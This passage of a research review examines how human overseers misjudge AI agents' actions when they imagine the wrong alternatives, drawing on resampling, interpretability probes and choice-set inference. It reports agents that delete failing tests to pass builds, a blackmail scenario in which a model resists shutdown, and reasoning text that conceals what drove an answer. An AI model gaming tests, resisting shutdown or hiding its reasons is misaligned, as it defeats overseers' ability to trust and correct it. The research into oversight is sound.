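In one of their questions, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer for the first 33 tokens. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June of a different year. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the distribution of final answers would have been completely different.

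In a physics question, the model's working reached the right answer, 8.9. But when it began to write the result, the first digit had a 54 per cent probability of being "9" and a 29 per cent probability of being "8". The model wrote 9.8, and from then on the wrong answer was almost certain. In a maths problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

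The researchers tested only 30 questions for each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per question. They found at least one sudden shift in 63 per cent of the questions about joining the last letters of names, but in none of those about coin flips. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

Newer models also behave differently across responses to the same prompt. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt from four open reasoning models. The prompts tested six behaviours, such as refusing a request or siding with a user who is in the wrong. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others. The true figures are probably higher, because ten samples will miss some alternatives. For example,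 an action with a 20 per cent chance fails to appear in ten runs about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

In one example, the model had a 70 per cent chance of complying with a request if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", and 40 per cent if it began "Alright, so I need to".

This is good evidence for the third premise, since beginning a thought with "Alright" does not make an engineer more likely to delete a test. Bigelow and colleagues make a similar comparison. Someone who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change their story to be about a hole, but a language model might. But they also expected most swaps to change only the wording of the text, and many of the continuations a model could write lead to similar outcomes.

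### Influential options

Resampling shows what else a model might have done, but not whether that alternative affected what it did. To find out, researchers have to look at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and then change them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, by breaking its activations down into *features*. These are patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

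Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed to suit. When features for "rabbit" or "green" were injected into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. So if someone asks why the model wrote "rabbit" rather than "habit", their foil is a word the model had represented and was ready to use. This looks a lot like what a human poet does, and it is some evidence against the third premise.

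The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Later work on open models gives a mixed picture:

- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". Features for "accountant" made the models write "an" rather than "a", and switching those features off made "an" less likely. Even the large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.
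- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.
- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the previous line in all three of the model families they tested, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.
- Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four small models. Replacing all the activations there with ones from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the replacement. He takes this as a limit on the earlier result rather than a refutation of it.

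Ma and Rui's result shows why finding a representation isn't enough. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. We could probably predict many of its later tokens from its activations, even though the model doesn't need to plan them.

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a model will call a tool, a decision closer to oversight than the choice of a rhyme. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning text. The probe scored above 0.90 in all four of their main tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They then shifted the activations towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions when the models reasoned first, while a shift in an unrelated direction reversed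 none. After a reversal, the reasoning text often contained a justification for the new decision.

Kortukov and colleagues' probes also predicted the more likely behaviour from activations partway through a response, with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found that the less certain a model is at a given token, the easier it is to steer there. Both results suggest that probable options leave some trace inside the model, though neither shows that the model compares them.

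Most of this evidence is about the option a model chose, and there is much less about foils, which are options it did not choose. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to find a route through a network that had two correct routes and one decoy. When a model took one correct route, its earlier activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. The ratio fell to 1.45 with longer routes. The study did not test whether the information about the unused route affected the model's choice.

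Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for something similar in Gemma-4-31B and didn't find it. He had the model choose between two branches of a small network and trained a probe to identify a particular point on the branch it didn't choose. The probe was right about both members of a matched pair of networks 2 per cent of the time, while a simple method that used only the text and the model's choice was right 19.5 per cent of the time. The model may still have represented the other branch, because the probe was a poor instrument. In later checks, its way of encoding the labels couldn't reliably pick out even some that appeared in the prompt.

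Sion also points out that a successful probe could mislead us. If it can detect which option the model chose, it may identify the unchosen option by elimination, even if the model never represented that option.

### Open options

To check whether an option was open, we mainly look at the agent's circumstances, such as its permissions, tools and instructions. The most direct test is to try the action with the same permissions. An option might also be closed because the model isn't capable of it, which we can check by telling the model to do it.

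An option doesn't count as considered just because it was available. Sion says this explicitly about his networks, where the branch the model didn't take was always available but was "not necessarily a counterfactual thought held by the model".

### Where the four come apart

Suppose we run the agent from the pinned-library example 100 times. It pins the library 70 times and deletes the test 30 times. In the run we are investigating, it pinned the library and wrote in its reasoning text that rewriting the calling code would be better but that it lacked permission. It didn't mention any other option.

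| Option | Named | Probable | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the calling code | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the failing test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for permission to edit the code | No | No | Yes |

The table leaves out influence, because we can't tell from the text or the counts which options were influential.

The agent named the rewrite but never attempted it. If an action doesn't occur in 100 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3 per cent. The "Baby Shark" example is similar but less clear-cut. The probe estimated the volume tool's chance at 16 per cent from activations rather than from repeated runs. When the researchers pushed the model towards calling a tool, it set the volume to 100 and gave reasons.

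Deleting the test was probable, but an overseer reading the reasoning text would find no sign of that. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found something like this on questions that people answer differently. The reasoning text largely determined which answer was most probable, while the relative probabilities of the other answers stayed implicit and depended mostly on what the model was already inclined to say.

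A model's reasoning text can also leave out what made an option probable. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and selected reasoning texts that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied part of each text into a prompt with no hint. The more of the text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

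We have treated the agent as choosing between pinning the library and deleting the test, but it could also have stopped and asked for permission, as the third row shows. It never did so in 100 runs and never wrote about it, although an engineer in its position might have thought of asking first.

### Explaining an act and criticising it

An explanation doesn't always need a foil that the model weighed. The missing permission explains why the agent pinned the library rather than rewriting the code, even if the agent never mentioned rewriting. But overseers often want to explain an action by what the model favours. If we say that the agent pinned the library rather than deleting the test because it cares about keeping tests intact, we imply that the agent considered deletion and that something about deletion led the agent to reject it. That kind of explanation requires the option to have been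 influential.

Overseers can seldom inspect activations, so they will usually have to rely on whether the option was probable. But if the same input leads to deletion in 30 runs out of 100, nothing in the input explains why the agent pinned the library on this run rather than deleting the test. A single randomly sampled token may have made the difference. We can still explain why pinning is more common, for example by changing the instructions and seeing whether deletion becomes rarer.

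Whether it is fair to criticise the agent for not taking an option depends mostly on whether that option was open. It is unfair to criticise the agent for not rewriting code that it had no permission to edit, however much it wrote about doing so. But we can reasonably criticise it for not asking, even though asking was neither named nor probable, since failing to consider an option can itself be a fault. The other senses still affect what the criticism should be, because an agent that thinks of asking and decides against it has a different problem from one that never thinks of it.

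### A set of options or a distribution over text

One could object that a language model has no determinate set of alternatives. Winikoff's agents have a tree of goals and plans, so we can list what else they could have done. A language model has only a probability distribution over text. Almost any text has some probability, including text in which the agent abandons the build to do something unrelated, so any list of alternatives depends on the probability cutoff we choose. Bigelow and colleagues chose 5 per cent, but they could have chosen 1 or 10.

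*OLLM* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2026) lends this objection some support, because the model it describes needed extra parts to have a fixed set of options. The modified model chooses among ten learned options for each token. Sharma and colleagues also measured how uncertain a similar, unmodified model was as it solved maths problems. About 15 per cent of tokens were nearly settled in advance. At about 58 per cent, the model was at least as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Even the added options are for the next token, though, not for a whole action like deleting a test.

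The objection is right that there is no list, but we don't need one to compare an overseer's foil with the model's alternatives. As Sion notes, a probability distribution can itself represent several possible futures. The probability of an action is the total probability of all the texts in which the model performs it:

P(action | input) = Σ p(text | input), over every text in which the model performs the action

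We can then compare the probability of the overseer's foil with the probabilities of the fact and of other actions. In the example, the rewrite has a probability close to 0 and deletion has about 0.3. This makes foil mismatch a matter of degree, so nobody has to decide exactly which actions count as the model's alternatives.

Someone still has to decide which texts count as the same action. If the agent pins the library and also leaves a note asking for a proper fix, an overseer might count that as pinning or as a different, better action. We have the same problem when we describe what people do. The probabilities also depend on how the software picks tokens. A low *temperature* setting favours the most likely tokens, which makes unlikely actions even rarer, so we should resample with the settings the agent had when it acted.

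A token can also be probable for reasons unrelated to the task. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that when the context offers few clues, models rely on how common each word is in general. They do this more after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the". The effect weakens as coherent context builds up, and larger models generally show less of it. An agent well into a coding task has plenty of context, so word frequency probably affects how it describes deleting a test more than whether it deletes one.

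## How the two sets of alternatives differ, and how to measure it

No study has yet directly tested the fourth step of the argument, that an overseer's implicit foil often differs from the model's alternatives. The closest studies compare people with machines on related tasks, and they provide more evidence about some kinds of mismatch than others.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A foil can fail to match the model's alternatives in at least four ways:

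- *Missing foil.* The overseer compares the action with something the model would not have done. For example, the overseer of the pinned library imagines a rewrite, which the agent had no permission to make.
- *Overlooked alternative.* The model could easily have done something that never occurs to the overseer. For example, the agent deletes the failing test in 30 runs out of 100, but the overseer doesn't think of deletion.
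- *Different dimension.* The overseer and the model vary different things, such as what to do, how to do it, when to do it or whether to act at all. For example, the overseer wonders why the agent didn't wait until Monday, but the agent always starts at once and varies only the fix.
- *Different detail.* One description is much broader than the other. For example, the overseer has "a proper fix" in mind, while the agent's runs differ over which old version to pin.

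A missing foil and an overlooked alternative often occur together, as with the pinned library, but not always. An overseer might think of deleting the test, dismiss it as something no decent engineer would do, and still judge the pin against a rewrite.

The questions people ask about plans give some idea of which dimensions they vary when they imagine alternatives. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people the output of an automated planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The participants asked 168 questions. The researchers classified 92 as asking why an action was or wasn't in the plan, 35 as asking why the planner used one action rather than another, and 24 as being about order or timing. The other 17 had no contrast or fell outside the study's scope.

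If overseers of coding agents ask similar questions, their most common foil may be the agent not taking the action it took. But the researchers put each question into a category with a fully stated foil, so they may have put a bare "why did it do that?" under "rather than not doing it" even when the person had a different foil in mind.

### Disagreement and ignorance

An overseer can object to an action without any foil mismatch. Suppose the overseer and the agent both consider only pinning and deletion, and the agent pins, but the overseer would have preferred deletion because the test is obsolete. Telling the overseer what the agent's options were would not resolve this disagreement, but it might well change the mind of an overseer who had been comparing the pin with a rewrite.

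Ignorance of the facts is also different from a mismatch, although it can cause one, as when the overseer doesn't know about the agent's permissions. An overseer who considers exactly the options the agent had may still misjudge the pin because they don't know that the old library has a security hole. A mismatch can also occur when the overseer knows all the relevant facts. Engineers know that tests can be deleted, but an engineer reviewing a pinned library may not think of that option.

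Krarup and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that questions about a plan can arise because the user and the planner have different models of the situation or because one of them reasons imperfectly. They also cite earlier work on mission planning that traced many questions to differences in preferences.

### How people and algorithms edit images

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) compared the changes people make to an image with the changes algorithms make. The image classifiers it studied were small and sorted pictures into a handful of classes, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

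A classifier had learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The researchers showed 42 computer science students 50 images that it had mislabeled, such as a 5 it had read as a 3, along with the classifier's label and the correct one. The students drew or erased parts of the images to help the classifier label them correctly. In a pilot, five students did the same for 30 sketches from QuickDraw, a collection of doodles drawn in 20 seconds.

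The researchers then ran four algorithms on the same images. Algorithms of this kind typically search for a small change that flips the label. To compare the size of the edits, the researchers used two standard distances between the original image I and the edited image I′, adding up over every pixel i:

L1 = Σ |Iᵢ − I′ᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (Iᵢ − I′ᵢ)² )

On the digits, people made larger edits than three of the algorithms on both measures. The exception was Revise, which generates a new image rather than adjusting the old one. Its edits were larger than people's on L1 and about the same size on L2. Half of the 42 students had been told to make the smallest possible changes. They edited less than the other half, but still more than the algorithms that aim for small changes.

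People seem to have aimed for a typical member of the correct class. When the classifier mistook a sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom, people fixed the error by adding rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels in ways that are hard to see. The researchers also identified *prototypes*, the images most representative of each class, and measured how similarly the classifier would treat the prototypes and the edited images. In both datasets, people's edits were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's.

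Other measures were less one-sided. The classifier's average confidence in the correct label was 0.94 for the digits people had edited and 0.66 for those the best algorithm had edited. But on a test of whether an edited digit was an outlier, where higher is better, Revise scored 0.32 and people scored 0.06.

The researchers averaged everyone's edits to an image before making these comparisons. This can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the distance from the original to the averaged image is never more than the average distance from the original to each edited image. It may have made the edits look more typical, though, since an average of many drawings can be closer to a prototype than any one of them.

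The finding about size may not carry over to text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) reports that text edits made by an algorithm and by people were similar in size (0.179 and 0.149, respectively) but generally changed different parts of the text. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the people's edits were meant to change the true label, while the algorithm's were meant to change a model's prediction.

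### Which sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how a language model used its own reasoning text. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems, and split the reasoning texts into sentences. To find out whether a target sentence t depended on an earlier sentence c, they removed c, kept everything else, and had the model write the target sentence again. In symbols, t depends on c if

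M(q, S) ≉ M(q, S without c)

Here q is the maths problem, S is all the reasoning text before the target, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers used another language model to judge whether the meaning had changed, and discarded borderline cases.

They then recruited 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree and gave them all the same 50 questions. Each question highlighted a target sentence and four earlier ones, and the target depended on exactly one of the four. As a hint, participants saw the beginning of what the model wrote when that earlier sentence was missing.

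In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The model could presumably still get the distance from the problem if the earlier mention were removed. When the "Hmm" sentence was removed, it started to work out what to find first instead of listing the facts.

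On average, people got 29 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and people who knew more about AI did no better. The average was 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent for Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. The main analysis of that gap allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so the gap may partly reflect which sentences were in the test.

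Majority votes did somewhat better, but the paper gives two figures for their accuracy on high-agreement questions, the 25 where at least half of the participants chose the same answer. The abstract reports 42 per cent, and the main text reports 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure must be right, because 42 per cent of 25 is 10.5. The main text also reports 40 per cent for the most popular answer across all 50 questions.

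#### Is the test fair?

Removing a sentence arguably puts the model in an unnatural situation. The model would probably never have written the text with that gap, so its next sentence may show how it responds to the gap rather than how it had used the missing sentence. Macar and colleagues warn that artificial edits can understate or distort a sentence's influence, because models try to correct apparent errors and often restate a removed idea.

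Levy and colleagues made the models always pick the most likely next token, so that only the removal could change the result. This causes another problem when two possible sentences are almost equally likely. Removing a minor remark could then change which one the model writes, and the test would count that as a dependence, even though readers could hardly be blamed for missing it.

Resampling avoids both problems, because it leaves the text as the model wrote it and measures changes in probability. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models continue 50 times from each point in their reasoning. They measured the importance of a step by how much it changed the chance of reaching a given answer, usually the one the model had originally given:

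A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the model has added step a. In one maths problem, the model began two steps by writing that it might have made a mistake. The steps looked equally important, but one made no difference to the chance and the other raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Resampled steps often repeat the original, so *Thought Anchors* (2025) proposes a measure that counts only those with a different meaning.

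Du and colleagues then asked AI judges to find the important steps by reading the text. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training helped a lot when the model's answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. So the low scores in Levy and colleagues' study are probably not just a product of the removal test. However, Du and colleagues' judges were language models rather than people, and most of the texts they read came from a very small model.

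*State over Tokens* (2025), a follow-up to the study with human readers, describes reasoning text as plausible but not faithful. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Reasoning text can present a valid and convincing route to an answer that the model reached another way.

#### What the two studies leave out

Neither Delaney and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues measured which alternative outputs people had in mind. Both gave participants the foil. The students editing images knew the correct label, and the people reading reasoning text saw the beginning of the alternative sentence. Participants only had to work out what would have led to the foil, and their answers still differed from the machines'.

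This makes it more plausible that overseers misunderstand why a model did one thing rather than another, but it doesn't show whether they have the wrong alternative in mind. The algorithms in the image study don't represent a model's alternatives well either, because they search for changes to the input that may have played no part in the classifier's decision.

### Measuring foil mismatch directly

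Researchers could measure foil mismatch with methods that already exist:

1. Choose a set of ordinary tasks and record what the agent does on each.
2. Show overseers the task and the action, but no explanation, and ask them to write down what they thought the agent might have done instead.
3. Run the agent on the same task many times, with the same settings.
4. Mix the overseers' answers with descriptions of the agent's runs, and group together those that describe the same action.
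5. Compare how common each group is among the overseers and among the runs.

The second step is the hardest to get right. The question should come after the action, because what people think in hindsight could have happened predicts their foils better than what they expected beforehand. It should also come before any explanation, since an explanation can suggest a foil. Overseers should see the action in the form they normally would, because people who read about an action imagine different alternatives from people who watch it.

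Free text matters because a menu can leave out the option people would have chosen. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds two options, one of them a compromise, to moral dilemmas that originally had two. People and most of the fifteen models tested then chose the compromise most often. Besch and Gerstenberg, who used a menu of three foils, suggest that future work let people generate their own.

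But some people may have no foil to report. Miller warns that getting a contrast case from a person "may be difficult or even infeasible", and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that users may be exploring a plan without any particular alternative in mind. Overseers should therefore be able to answer "nothing in particular". Even with that option, the request may prompt people to invent a foil. To check for this, some overseers could write a why-question first and then say what they meant by it.

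Another danger is that participants will ask a chatbot for their answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) mentions a small pilot that crowdsourced human responses. The researchers suspected that language models had written most of them, so they didn't use the data. This problem would invalidate a study of foil mismatch, because the researchers would be comparing one model's alternatives with another's. Testing overseers in person would be safer.

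The third step has good precedents. Macar and colleagues ran models 100 times from each sentence of the models' reasoning in the blackmail scenario and sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They say the main limitation of resampling is how much computation it needs, and a coding task that takes an agent hours would need even more.

For the fourth step, *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) describes a simple way to group the answers. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It takes the first answer, groups it with every sufficiently similar answer, and repeats this with the remaining answers. Each group's share is its size divided by the total number of answers. The similarity threshold determines how much detail counts, so a strict threshold might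 separate two ways of pinning the library, while a loose one might merge pinning with rewriting.

Automatic grouping also makes mistakes. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), two trained classifiers agreed with people 78 and 79 per cent of the time about whether two responses meant the same thing. If the agent's actions are described in one style and the overseers' foils in another, a program may also group them by style. It would be better to reduce both to short, plain descriptions and have people sort them without knowing which came from the agent.

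### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Forty overseers read about the pinned library and write down what they thought the agent might have done instead. Four of them have no particular alternative in mind. We run the agent 100 times without permission to edit the calling code, as before, and another 100 times with permission.

| Option | Overseers' main foil | Runs without permission | Runs with permission |
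|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the library (the fact) | – | 70 | 50 |
| Rewrite the calling code | 22 | 0 | 35 |
| Ask before going further | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Delete the failing test | 6 | 30 | 10 |

The fact can't be its own foil, so we leave out the runs in which the agent pinned the library. Let h(k) be the share of the 36 foils that fall in group k, and m(k) the share of the remaining runs that do. The overlap is

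overlap = Σ min(h(k), m(k))

It is 0 if the two sets have nothing in common and 1 if they match exactly.

Without permission, all 30 remaining runs end in deletion, which is the foil for 6 of the 36 overseers, so the overlap is about 0.17. With permission, the remaining 50 runs divide into 70 per cent rewriting, 10 per cent asking and 20 per cent deletion. If the overseers' foils stay the same, the overlap is 0.61 + 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.88. The mismatch without permission therefore comes almost entirely from a setting the overseers may not know about.

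To interpret 0.88, we need to know how well people match each other. If we split these 36 overseers into two random groups of 18, the groups would overlap by only about 0.83 on average, because small groups differ by chance. So with permission, the agent's alternatives match the overseers' foils about as well as we can expect. Besch and Gerstenberg used the same kind of baseline when they compared models' choices of foil with people's.

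A single figure for overlap hides some of the differences between kinds of mismatch. Without permission, 30 of the 36 overseers have a missing foil, since the agent never rewrote the code or asked. To find out how many overlooked deletion, we would also have to ask them what other options they had thought of. If 12 of those 30 then mention deletion, only 18 overlooked it.

The result also depends on how the alternatives are grouped. If we count asking for permission as part of rewriting the code, the overlap with permission rises from 0.88 to 0.97, while the overlap without permission stays at 0.17. Researchers should report the overlap at more than one level of detail, and be suspicious of any mismatch that disappears when the groups get slightly broader.

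This procedure measures which options were probable but not whether they were influential. It also gives every mismatch the same weight, although an overseer who overlooks deletion may misjudge the agent far more than one who overlooks a slightly older version of the library.

### What would count against the fourth step

The overlap for one task is weak evidence of how often foils and alternatives differ. To test the fourth step, researchers would need to measure the overlap on many tasks that are typical of what agents do, rather than tasks chosen because a mismatch seems likely. If it were usually close to the overlap between two groups of overseers, the fourth step would be wrong for tasks of that kind.

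*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares language models' open-ended writing with people's, using other people's responses as a reference. Both models and people covered typical human responses better than unusual ones, but the models fell further behind people on the unusual ones. If coding agents are similar, their alternatives will usually include the most popular foils, and the mismatches will mostly involve overseers with less common ideas.

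The pinned library is an exception to this pattern because the agent lacked the most popular foil. Permissions, tools and instructions can rule out an option that the model would otherwise often choose. Researchers could estimate how much these restrictions matter by running each task with and without them, as in the example, and measuring how much the overlap changes.

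## How a wrong foil changes what an overseer infers about a model's values

*Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* points out that what we can infer about a friend's taste when he goes to see a comedy depends partly on what else was playing. If the cinema was showing only comedies, we can infer almost nothing about whether he likes them.

An overseer who sees the agent pin the library has the same problem. The pin is evidence about the agent's values, the stable preferences that would let us predict its choices in new situations. But we can't tell what it shows about those values until we know what else the agent could have done. The fifth premise, that foil mismatch shifts the overseer's judgments, is easier to test for values than for most other judgments, because we can calculate how large the shift should be.

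### Choices as evidence

The calculation comes from robotics. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe a general way for a robot to learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. They treat the person's behaviour as a choice from a set of options. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot should infer that the person preferred it to stop rather than carry on. Jeon and colleagues call this *reward-rational implicit choice*, "reward-rational" because people tend to choose what they value more and "implicit" because the options often go unstated.

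The probability that someone chooses a particular option is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

Here C is the choice set, c is the option chosen, and θ stands for the chooser's values. The number r(c) is how much a chooser with those values likes option c. The number β measures how reliably the chooser picks what it likes. If β is 0, the chooser picks at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks its favourite.

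To work backwards from the choice to the values, we use Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c, C) = P(c | θ, C) P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′, C) P(θ′), summing over every candidate θ′

P(θ) is the probability we gave to those values before seeing the choice, and P(θ | c, C) is the probability we should give them afterwards. A choice supports one set of values over another only if the choice was more likely under the first set. If C contains a single option, the chooser takes it whatever its values are, so we learn nothing about them.

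Jeon and colleagues warn that we may get an implicit choice set wrong, which could lead us to draw the wrong conclusion about values. They had in mind a robot inferring a human's values, whereas an overseer is a human inferring an AI model's values. The same formula applies in both cases.

The formula assumes that the chooser has values and that its choices follow from them. This is a bigger assumption for a language model than for a shopper, since the way a model happens to begin its reasoning can change what it does. If the agent has no stable preference between the fixes, the overseer would be wrong to infer one from its choice, even with the right foil.

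### The pinned library in numbers

Suppose the agent is one of two types, and before seeing the pin the overseer thinks them equally likely. The careful type likes a proper fix best and hates deleting tests. The corner-cutting type likes whatever takes the least work. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Value to a careful agent | Value to a corner-cutting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the calling code | 3 | 0 |
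| Pin the library | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the failing test | 0 | 3 |

Both types value pinning at 2, so the pin by itself favours neither. Everything depends on what the overseer compares it with.

Let β be 1, and suppose the overseer assumes the agent could either pin the library or rewrite the code. A careful agent would then pin with probability e² / (e² + e³), or about 0.27, and a corner-cutting agent with probability e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88. Since the two types started out equally likely, the probability that an agent that pins is a corner-cutter is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77 per cent.

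| Options the overseer assumes | Chance that a careful agent pins | Chance that a corner-cutter pins | Probability of corner-cutting after a pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin or rewrite | 0.27 | 0.88 | 77% |
| Pin or delete | 0.88 | 0.27 | 23% |
| All three | 0.26 | 0.26 | 50% |

The agent had no permission to rewrite the code, so the second row is the right one, at least if we ignore the option of asking for permission. The overseer should think the agent is probably careful, but is instead just as confident that it cuts corners.

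This overseer has made two mistakes. They include the rewrite, which is a missing foil, and they leave out deletion, which is an overlooked alternative. An overseer who made only the first mistake would assume all three options and arrive at 50 per cent, so each mistake adds about 27 percentage points in this example.

The size of the error depends on the invented numbers. If the agent chose less reliably, with β at 0.5, the overseer would put the probability of corner-cutting at 66 per cent. With β at 2, they would put it at 89 per cent. An overseer who was initially 90 per cent sure that the agent was careful would put it at 27 per cent, when the right answer is about 3 per cent. But for any β above 0, the pin is evidence of corner-cutting if the alternative was a rewrite and evidence of care if the alternative was deletion.

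More evidence of the same kind increases the overseer's error. Suppose the overseer sees the agent pin a library in three separate runs. Under the wrong choice set, the probability of corner-cutting rises to 97 per cent, when it should fall to 3 per cent. A single deletion would reveal the mistake, because the overseer had assumed the agent couldn't delete anything. But a careful agent choosing between pinning and deleting would make no deletions in three runs about 68 per cent of the time.

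### What happens when a robot assumes the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of error in simulation. In their example, a robot watches someone buy peanuts. The shop sells a cheap packet and an expensive one with flashy packaging, and the shopper notices only the flashy one. If the robot assumes the shopper saw both, it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

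Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes by comparing the human's real choice set with the set the robot assumes. Each class is labelled with a letter and a number. The letter shows which sets contain the option that is best by the human's own values, out of all the options in either set. In the A classes both sets contain that option, and in the B classes only the robot's assumed set does. The number describes how the two sets are related.

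| Class | Which sets contain the best option | The robot's set compared with the human's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Each has options the other lacks | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only the robot's | Larger | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only the robot's | Each has options the other lacks | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because a smaller set cannot contain an option that the larger one lacks. They also leave out cases where only the human's set contains the best option. The human would choose it, which would immediately reveal that the robot's assumption was wrong.

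*Regret* here means how much worse the robot does, by the human's true values, than it would have done if it had known the right choice set. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to bring the robot's inference closer to those values.

The simulated human demonstrated routes across four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. Each route started in the top left corner, with the goal in the bottom right, and could last up to 35 steps. The robot knew how much the human valued reaching the goal, but had to infer the values the human assigned to lava and to each extra step. For each class and each grid, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets. The human demonstrated the best route in their own set. The robot updated its beliefs once using the right set and once using the wrong one, then planned a route from each set of updated beliefs.

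The median regret was 0 in every class. Usually the wrong choice set didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change what it did. But the maximum was 24.7 in class B3, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. B3 had 24 cases with a mean regret of 2.06, so the worst case alone made up about half of the total regret in that class. Similarly, an overseer with the wrong foil may usually do no harm but occasionally do a great deal.

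B3 is so bad because it is the only class in which the human's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the human has only two poor routes to choose from and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's set is shorter and crosses less lava. The robot therefore infers that the human likes lava and long walks, when the human actually dislikes both.

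#### The pinned library is in the worst class

If the agent is careful, an overseer who assumes the choice was "pin or rewrite" makes a B3 error. Only the overseer's set includes rewriting, which is the best of the three options for a careful agent, and the overseer leaves out deleting the test, which the agent could have done. By a careful agent's values, pinning is the worst option in the overseer's set, so the overseer's inference moves away from the truth, as with the robot that decided its human liked lava.

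A corner-cutting agent would most like to delete the test, an option the overseer left out. If it always took its favourite option, it would delete the test and the overseer would notice. At β = 1, though, it pins about 27 per cent of the time, and the overseer then reaches the right conclusion for a bad reason.

#### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero if the human would make the same choice from either set and swapping the real and assumed sets gives an equally likely case. The regret from mistaking one set for the other is then equal and opposite to the regret from the reverse mistake, so the two cancel out. This is why the mean regrets for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign.

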